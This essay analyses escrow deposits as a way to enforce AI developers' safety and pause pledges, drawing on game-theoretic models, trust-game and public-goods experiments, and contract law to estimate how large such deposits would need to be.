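The most detailed discussion of escrow concerns governments. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Adversaries who doubted this might attack before the United States became too strong. One speculative option is for the United States to put money, other assets or computing power into escrow and forfeit them if it breaks its promise.

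Patell and Guest argue that spending a lot of money would be less convincing than putting assets in escrow. An aggressive country would also be willing to pay to avoid an attack until it was strong enough to win, and the money already spent would not change what it gained by breaking its word later. Escrow would reduce that gain, because the country could recover its assets only by keeping its promise. By the same reasoning, a developer that spends heavily on safety research has not given itself a financial reason to keep a pause commitment.

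The reward for breaking a pledge may grow faster than the deposit, a difficulty Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. If powerful AI brings enormous wealth and military strength, a deposit that looks large today could become trivial. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to roughly $1.75 trillion in November. A $1 billion deposit would have fallen from about 0.26% of the company's value to 0.06% in nine months.

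Intentions can also change after the promise, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Standard models of such promises assume that a country's character stays the same, but elections bring in new leaders, and existing leaders may want more as they gain power. A developer can also acquire a new chief executive or new shareholders. A deposit gives a founder's successors the same financial reason to keep the promise that the founder had, even if they don't share the founder's sincerity. But it has to be large enough to deter the most ambitious successor, who may be unknown when the amount is set.

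Patell and Guest suggest increasing the stake as the economy grows, or using assets that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. If the United States got its assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping AI chips indefinitely in a country over which the United States has little control. The United States could use the chips remotely unless it broke its promise, in which case the host could seize or destroy them. Chips might suit companies better than states, because a developer is less likely than a powerful country to try to recover them by force, but they would need regular replacement as they became outdated.

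### A model of sanctioned promises

A developer that lost its chips would lose speed as well as money. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses lost speed as the penalty in a model that compares voluntary promises with rules that apply to everyone. Two developers race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. A safe developer pays a small cost each round and advances at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and advances faster, at speed 1.5 in the main examples, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been more successful.

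Because the prize is so large, we can ignore the smaller costs and earnings along the way. Let *r* be the chance of disaster. Two unsafe developers share the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it with a probability of only 1 − *r*. They do better as a pair if

1.5 × (1 − *r*) > 1,

which means that *r* is below about 33%. An individual developer is tempted to be unsafe at much higher levels of risk, because it wins the whole prize against a safe rival instead of half. Against one safe and one unsafe rival it collects three half-prizes, compared with one for a safe developer, so unsafe behaviour spreads if

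3 × 1.5 × (1 − *r*) > 1,

or if *r* is below about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, both developers would be better off if both were safe, but without rules they tend to end up unsafe.

A blanket rule that slows down every unsafe developer can help in this middle range. But when the penalty is strong and easy to impose, the rule also suppresses risk-taking below 33%, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues instead let developers choose whether to promise to be safe, and penalise only those that break that promise. If both developers promise, each must be safe in every round, but if either refuses, both may take risks without penalty.

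Voluntary promises then do better than no rules in the middle range of risk. The developers most willing to promise behave safely only with a partner that has also promised, so a developer that refuses gains no advantage over them. When risk is low, developers decline to promise, which avoids the excessive caution of a blanket rule. Promises also outperform a blanket rule in much of the middle range if imposing a penalty lowers the payoff of the developer that imposes it. The results are similar when an outside institution imposes the penalty.

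The penalty in the main examples is severe, reducing a cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe developer. A milder penalty that reduces the cheater's speed to 1 produces weaker results in the middle range. Nobody knows how large a deposit would have to be to match either penalty.

The model also assumes that others can detect cheating, and it rules out a developer withdrawing its promise midway through the race, as Anthropic did. In the model, a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's gains but harms nobody outside the race, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If the public were also harmed, unsafe development would be beneficial under a narrower range of conditions, and the case for mandatory rules would be stronger.

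### No known deposits

No frontier developer is known to have posted a deposit, escrow or surety bond to back a safety pledge. A private arrangement could exist, but the developer would have good reason to announce it, since a secret deposit would do little to reassure the public.

The closest practice to posting a bond or using escrow is for developers to set aside money for lawsuits. According to EconoFact, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much insurance as it might need, and some AI companies have considered reserving investors' money to cover the gap. Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion settlement in what Sellers identifies as a copyright case. A developer that reserves money this way keeps control of it and would spend it on a judgment or settlement rather than forfeit it for breaking a safety pledge.

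## How large a deposit on a pause pledge would have to be

No frontier developer appears to have staked a deposit on a safety pledge, so we have to estimate how large one would need to be. Under the basic rule, an able developer keeps its pledge if the expected loss from breaking it, *pD* + *R*, is at least the compliance cost *C*. This rule assumes that a developer that keeps its pledge always gets its deposit back. But whoever judges a pause pledge will sometimes be wrong, because evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold is often ambiguous.

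### Allowing for mistaken penalties

Let *q* be the chance that a developer that keeps its pledge loses the deposit anyway. Keeping the pledge then costs *C* + *qD*, and breaking it costs *pD* + *R*. The developer keeps it if

*C* + *qD* ≤ *pD* + *R*,

which rearranges to

*D* ≥ (*C* − *R*) / (*p* − *q*).

This works only if *p* is greater than *q*. If the judge is as likely to penalise a developer that paused as one that didn't, no deposit is large enough. If *R* is greater than *C*, the developer will keep its pledge without a deposit.

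Here is an illustrative example. A company is worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading. It has pledged to pause for three months, about twice as long as the delay Anthropic announced in November, and the pause would cost it 2% of its value, or $35 billion. Breaking the pledge would cost it $5 billion in reputation, staff and customers. It has a 50% chance of losing the deposit if it breaks the pledge and a 10% chance if it keeps it. The deposit must be at least

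($35 billion − $5 billion) / (0.5 − 0.1) = $75 billion.

The deposit would be nearly as large as the $81 billion Anthropic initially raised in its share offering, and larger than the whole catastrophe bond market. If there were no mistaken penalties, $60 billion would be enough.

All these inputs are guesses, and the answer is sensitive to them. Each row of the table changes only the inputs it names.

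| Change to the example | Deposit needed |
|---|---|
| None | $75 billion |
| *p* rises to 0.9 and *q* falls to 0.02 | $34 billion |
| *p* falls to 0.3 | $150 billion |
| *q* rises to 0.3 | $150 billion |
| Breaking the pledge costs $20 billion in reputation | $37.5 billion |
| Breaking the pledge costs nothing in reputation | $87.5 billion |
| A longer pause costs 6% of the company's value | $250 billion |
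| The company is worth $5 trillion | $238 billion |

Better verification more than halves the required deposit. It also cuts the amount an honest developer can expect to forfeit by mistake from $7.5 billion to about $0.7 billion. A developer facing a deposit of this size should therefore be willing to pay for outside monitors.

A richer prize instead raises the required deposit, which can grow faster than the company's value. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, 2% is $7.6 billion, and the same formula gives a deposit of only $6.5 billion. By November the company's value had risen less than fivefold, but the required deposit had risen more than elevenfold, because the example keeps *R* at $5 billion. Patell and Guest described this growing-prize problem for escrow between states. The terms would have to require the company to add to the deposit as its value rises.

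A pledge to publish a safety report on time needs a far smaller deposit. Suppose that finishing the report by the deadline costs $2 million, missing it costs $500,000 in reputation, and anyone can check the date, so *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.01. A deposit of about $1.6 million is then enough. If the developer could meet the deadline only by delaying a launch, at a cost of $58 million as in the California example, the deposit would have to be about $61 million, which is still less than a thousandth of the deposit on the pause.

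### What a deposit that is too small does

In *Efficiency in the trust game*, Bracht and Feltovich (2007) tested this kind of threshold in the laboratory. They had 288 people, mostly students, play a game in pairs. An investor with two units of money could keep them or give them to a second player, the allocator, who then received eight units. The allocator could split the eight units evenly or cheat by keeping them all, which gained the allocator four more units. In some versions, the allocator first put money into escrow and lost it by cheating. An escrow of six units should therefore deter cheating, but an escrow of three should not.

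| Amount in escrow | Investors who invested | Allocators who then split the money |
|---|---|---|
| No escrow available | 40% | 41% |
| 3 units, the most available, chosen by the allocator | 59% | 39% |
| 6 units, chosen by the allocator | 92% | 97% |
| 6 units, imposed by the experimenters | 100% | 95% |

The large escrow worked almost perfectly, whether or not the allocator had chosen it. The small one led more investors to hand over their money but did not make allocators more honest. A token deposit on a safety pledge could similarly reassure the public without changing what the developer does. Investors gradually learned to distrust the small escrow over the experiment's ten rounds, but the public might see a developer face the decision to pause only once.

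The stakes were a few pounds, and the computer never made a mistake about who had cheated (*p* = 1 and *q* = 0). The experiment therefore shows that people respond to a deposit they are sure to lose if they cheat, but not how a company would behave if it had an even chance of cheating without losing its deposit.

### Why a developer would post it

In the experiment, allocators who could put six units into escrow did so 76% of the time. They had good reason to, since investors seldom trusted those who chose to put up less. A developer lacks this incentive if its customers and investors will deal with it anyway.

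If a developer's investors expect a return of 8% a year and the escrow account earns 4%, a $75 billion deposit costs the developer $3 billion a year. The developer bears this cost whether it keeps or breaks the pledge, so the cost affects only whether it makes the pledge in the first place. If there is a one-in-five chance that the pledge requires a pause during the year, the expected cost of the pause and of a mistaken penalty is 0.2 × ($35 billion + $7.5 billion), or $8.5 billion. With the $3 billion added, the pledge is worth making only if it brings the developer at least $11.5 billion a year in benefits.

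Customers could supply some of that by buying only from developers that post deposits. Governments that spend billions on AI have the most leverage to do this, and small businesses that want the best model have little. Insurers are unlikely to offer enough. In the catastrophe-bond example, a good safety record saved a developer $40 million a year on $1 billion of cover, about a seventieth of the cost of holding the deposit. Investors in sustainability-linked bonds accepted only slightly lower interest in return for a promise backed by a financial penalty, which suggests that they wouldn't pay much for a pause pledge backed by a deposit.

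The remaining possibility is a law requiring developers to post the deposit before training the largest models, as a mine must post a bond before it can open. The pledge would then no longer be purely voluntary, even if the developer still wrote its terms. A $1.6 million deposit on a promised report costs only about $64,000 a year to hold, so one large customer could easily get a developer to post it.

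### Deposits that rivals post together

Rivals have another reason to post deposits if they do it together, because each gets the others' restraint in return. Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, designed such a scheme for problems like climate change, where no authority can punish a country that breaks its promise. Every party first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If any party refuses, the others get their money back and nobody is bound. If all pay, each gets its deposit back only if it makes its agreed contribution.

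Suppose five developers are considering a pause that would cost each of them $35 billion. Each company's pause lowers the risk of a disaster by an amount worth $10 billion to each of the five. A developer that pauses alone loses $25 billion. If all five pause, each gains $50 billion in safety at a cost of $35 billion, which leaves it $15 billion better off. But each would do even better by carrying on while the other four paused, because it would save $35 billion and lose only $10 billion in safety.

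In Gerber and Wichardt's scheme, a deposit of more than $25 billion removes the temptation to break the pledge. Once everyone has paid, each developer does best by pausing, whatever the others do. Paying is also safe, because a developer gets its money back if anyone else refuses to pay.

That changes slightly if the institution keeps a fee. With a fee of 4%, the deposit must be a little over $26 billion, and a developer that pays when others refuse loses about $1 billion, so there are two stable outcomes, one in which all five pay and one in which nobody does. The model also assumes that the institution never makes a mistake. If it instead has the earlier 50% chance of catching a violation and 10% chance of wrongly finding one, the deposit would have to be $62.5 billion, and each developer that kept its pledge would wrongly lose $6.25 billion of it on average. Before any fee, a joint pause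 would still leave each developer $8.75 billion better off.

Rivals' restraint can also reduce the deposit each developer needs, because much of what a developer loses by pausing is its position relative to competitors. In the earlier game between North and South, North gains $30 million by breaking its pledge if South breaks its own, but only $20 million if South keeps it. With the same chances of detection and error and no loss of reputation, the required deposit falls from $75 million to $50 million. The smaller deposit is enough only if each company expects the other to keep its pledge. In a real race, rivals' restraint could instead increase the required deposit, if a few months' head start over paused rivals were enough to win outright.

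Deposits might help most when a race is about to end, because rival clauses fail once the companies have no future cooperation to lose. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli et al., 2026) shows that players can sustain cooperation in games with a known end by placing a refundable sum with an intermediary in each period. Players pay voluntarily at every stage, and only the intermediary has to commit in advance, by fixing the rule for refunds.

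Laboratory tests support the all-or-nothing version. In the experiment in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013), participants decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit, then how much to contribute to a shared good. Members who contributed as agreed got their deposits back. If too few people joined, everyone received an immediate refund and played without an agreement. Groups achieved nearly the best possible result when the agreement needed everyone to join, but deposits worked far less well, and sometimes made matters worse, when it needed only some of them.

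A second study, Cherry and McEvoy (2017), *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, found that deposits still worked well when participants were unsure how much the shared good was worth. Even deposits too small to deter cheating helped, apparently by giving people a way to coordinate. The three-unit escrow failed in a different situation, where Bracht and Feltovich's allocator moved last and had nothing more to gain from the investor's trust. People contributing to a shared good may be willing to cooperate if they expect others to, and a modest deposit can create that expectation. Developers that sincerely want to slow down together are in a similar position, so a joint deposit might help them even if it is well below the formula's figure.

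But requiring everyone to join gives each developer a veto, and a company that is behind has reason to use it. The scheme would need to cover every company close enough to the frontier to profit from the others' pause, including Chinese ones. It would probably also need protection from antitrust law.

Some developers could not afford the deposit. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing a large goal into steps and returning the deposits after each one, so that members can reuse the money. A three-month pause could become three one-month pauses, each with about a third of the deposit. But a developer could then pause for one month and decline to pay the next deposit without breaking any promise. It might still pay if it expected its rivals to resume development otherwise, which is a reason to use steps only in a joint scheme.

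### Who holds the money and decides

The deposit's holder should be independent of the developer and gain nothing from a forfeiture. A bank or public trustee could hold cash or government securities. Patell and Guest point out that a country with powerful AI might be able to steal assets back from escrow, so a holder of $75 billion should probably not rely on the developer's models for security.

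Deciding whether a breach has occurred is harder. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a system for much smaller promises by companies that provide AI agents, such as a promise that an email assistant will write only to people on a list. The provider expresses the promise as a rule that software can check against a record of the agent's actions, and deposits collateral before anyone uses the agent. A user who suspects a violation files a challenge and puts up a bond, presumably to discourage frivolous claims. A verifier checks the record, and the escrow pays if the claim is valid.

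Part of a pause pledge could be checked with tamper-resistant logs, which could record whether a developer's chips are running a large training job if they covered all of its data centres. There is no simple rule yet for determining whether a model has become dangerous enough to require the pause. The deposit's terms should therefore have outside evaluators decide when the pause begins and use the logs to check whether the developer observed it.

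Gerber and Wichardt would have the institution withhold repayment until depositors prove that they kept their promise. This makes cheating harder but also makes mistakes more likely, because honest developers would find it difficult to prove that they did no secret training. Suppose this rule raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 and *q* from 0.1 to 0.3. The deposit in the main example would fall from $75 billion to $60 billion, but an honest developer's expected loss from mistakes would rise from $7.5 billion to $18 billion, so few would volunteer.

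Someone also has to pay the evaluators. In experiments by McEvoy (2008), members of an agreement contributed less to the shared good overall when they had to finance its enforcement. A levy on all large developers, whether or not they joined, would fund the evaluators without making membership more expensive.

A developer may also break a pause by accident, for instance if one team starts a training run that the pledge forbids. Hiding the run would give it an even chance of keeping its $75 billion deposit, which it would certainly lose by confessing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a "safe harbor", under which companies face smaller penalties for violations that they find through audits, disclose promptly and correct, with exceptions for serious cases or bad faith. If confessing cost only a tenth of the deposit, or $7.5 billion, the developer would do better to confess. To prevent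 deliberate abuse of the discount, the developer should have to stop the run and restart the full three-month pause when it does.

### Changing the pledge and spending the forfeited money

The terms have to last for a fixed period so that a developer can't withdraw its pledge and its money together. During that period, the developer may strengthen the pledge but can't weaken it without the deposit holder's consent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests a similar arrangement for computer chips. A company could commit its chips to a set of rules for a fixed time, in a way that rivals could verify and even the company couldn't reverse. It could make the commitment only if the rivals did the same. Companies would also promise to renew their commitments well before they ran out, so that a refusal would give the others warning.

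A deposit could follow the same timetable. If it lasted two years and the developer had to decide on renewal six months before the end, customers and regulators would have half a year to respond to a refusal. A longer term would bind the developer for longer, but the pledge would be more likely to become outdated as the technology changed.

The size of the deposit also depends on where forfeited money goes. In Bracht and Feltovich's experiment it disappeared, so nobody gained by accusing an honest player. Paying it to competitors would give them a reason to make false accusations, and paying it to the evaluators would be worse. Safety research is an attractive use, but a developer that values such research loses less by funding it. If each forfeited dollar is still worth 40 cents to the developer, the deposit in the example has to rise from $75 billion to $125 billion. Sending the money to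 general public revenue would be a better deterrent, as long as the officials who decide on forfeiture don't control the spending.

### Whether courts would enforce it

Courts in many countries refuse to enforce contract terms that punish a breach instead of compensating for it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) compares how strict they are. In England, since *Cavendish v Makdessi* and *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), a term is an unlawful penalty only if the burden is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the other party in performance. The interest need not be financial. In *ParkingEye*, it was the orderly running of a car park, and the court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who overstayed. Under the US Restatement, an influential summary of contract law, the sum payable must be reasonable in relation to the loss, and Bauer notes that interests beyond that loss do not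 count.

A $75 billion deposit would probably fail the American test if a single customer held the contract, because the customer might lose nothing when the developer broke its pause. The public has an enormous interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but it isn't a party to the contract. A joint agreement is easier to defend. If South breaks its pledge while North keeps its own, North's quarterly profit falls from $60 million to nothing, a loss larger than the $50 million deposit.

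Lawyers can also write the payment as part of the main bargain, a substitute that Bauer considers in the paper's model. The developer could pay the money into a trust outright and earn it back in stages, with each month of verified compliance. If it broke the pledge, it would fail to earn back the rest, but would owe no penalty. A court might still treat the loss as a penalty despite the wording. Legislation would be safer, as it is for clean-up bonds, whose forfeiture rests on statutes and regulations.

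### When a penalty becomes a price

A deposit might also make breaking the pledge seem more acceptable. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for collecting their children more than ten minutes late. Late pickups roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently come to think of lateness as a service they could buy.

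Such a change reduces *R* in the formula. A developer that forfeits its deposit could tell its staff and customers that it has paid what it owed. If this eliminated the whole $5 billion reputational loss in the main example, the deposit would have to rise from $75 billion to $87.5 billion. The increase is manageable because reputation provided little of the deterrence. This effect is more dangerous when guilt or embarrassment is the main deterrent and the new penalty is tiny, as at the day-care centres.

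Bracht and Feltovich looked for this effect but found only weak evidence of it. Allocators with three units in escrow split the money about as often as those without the escrow option. The terms could discourage developers from treating forfeiture as payment for permission by stating that the pledge remains in force after a forfeiture and requiring a new deposit.

### A pause that has become harmful

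A large deposit might force a developer to pause when continuing would be safer. If Anthropic was right that pausing alone lets careless rivals set the pace of development, the deposit could put those rivals ahead.

A developer that believed the pause was harmful could still break its pledge and risk losing the deposit. That risk would at least test its sincerity, as damages do in an efficient breach. But the test measures how much the developer is willing to pay, and a company that cares mainly about profit might comply with a harmful pause because the deposit is so large. A developer with less money at stake would also find it easier to act on the belief that the pause was harmful.

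An independent panel could release the developer from the pause if the panel found that a less careful rival was about to overtake the developer. But every exemption gives developers another argument to try when they simply want to continue. If this lowered *p* in the main example from 0.5 to 0.35, the deposit would have to rise from $75 billion to $120 billion. A joint deposit reduces the need for such an exemption, because the most dangerous rivals have paused too. Where some rivals have not joined, capping the pause at three months would limit the harm from a mistaken pause, but it would also let the developer resume before its safeguards were ready.
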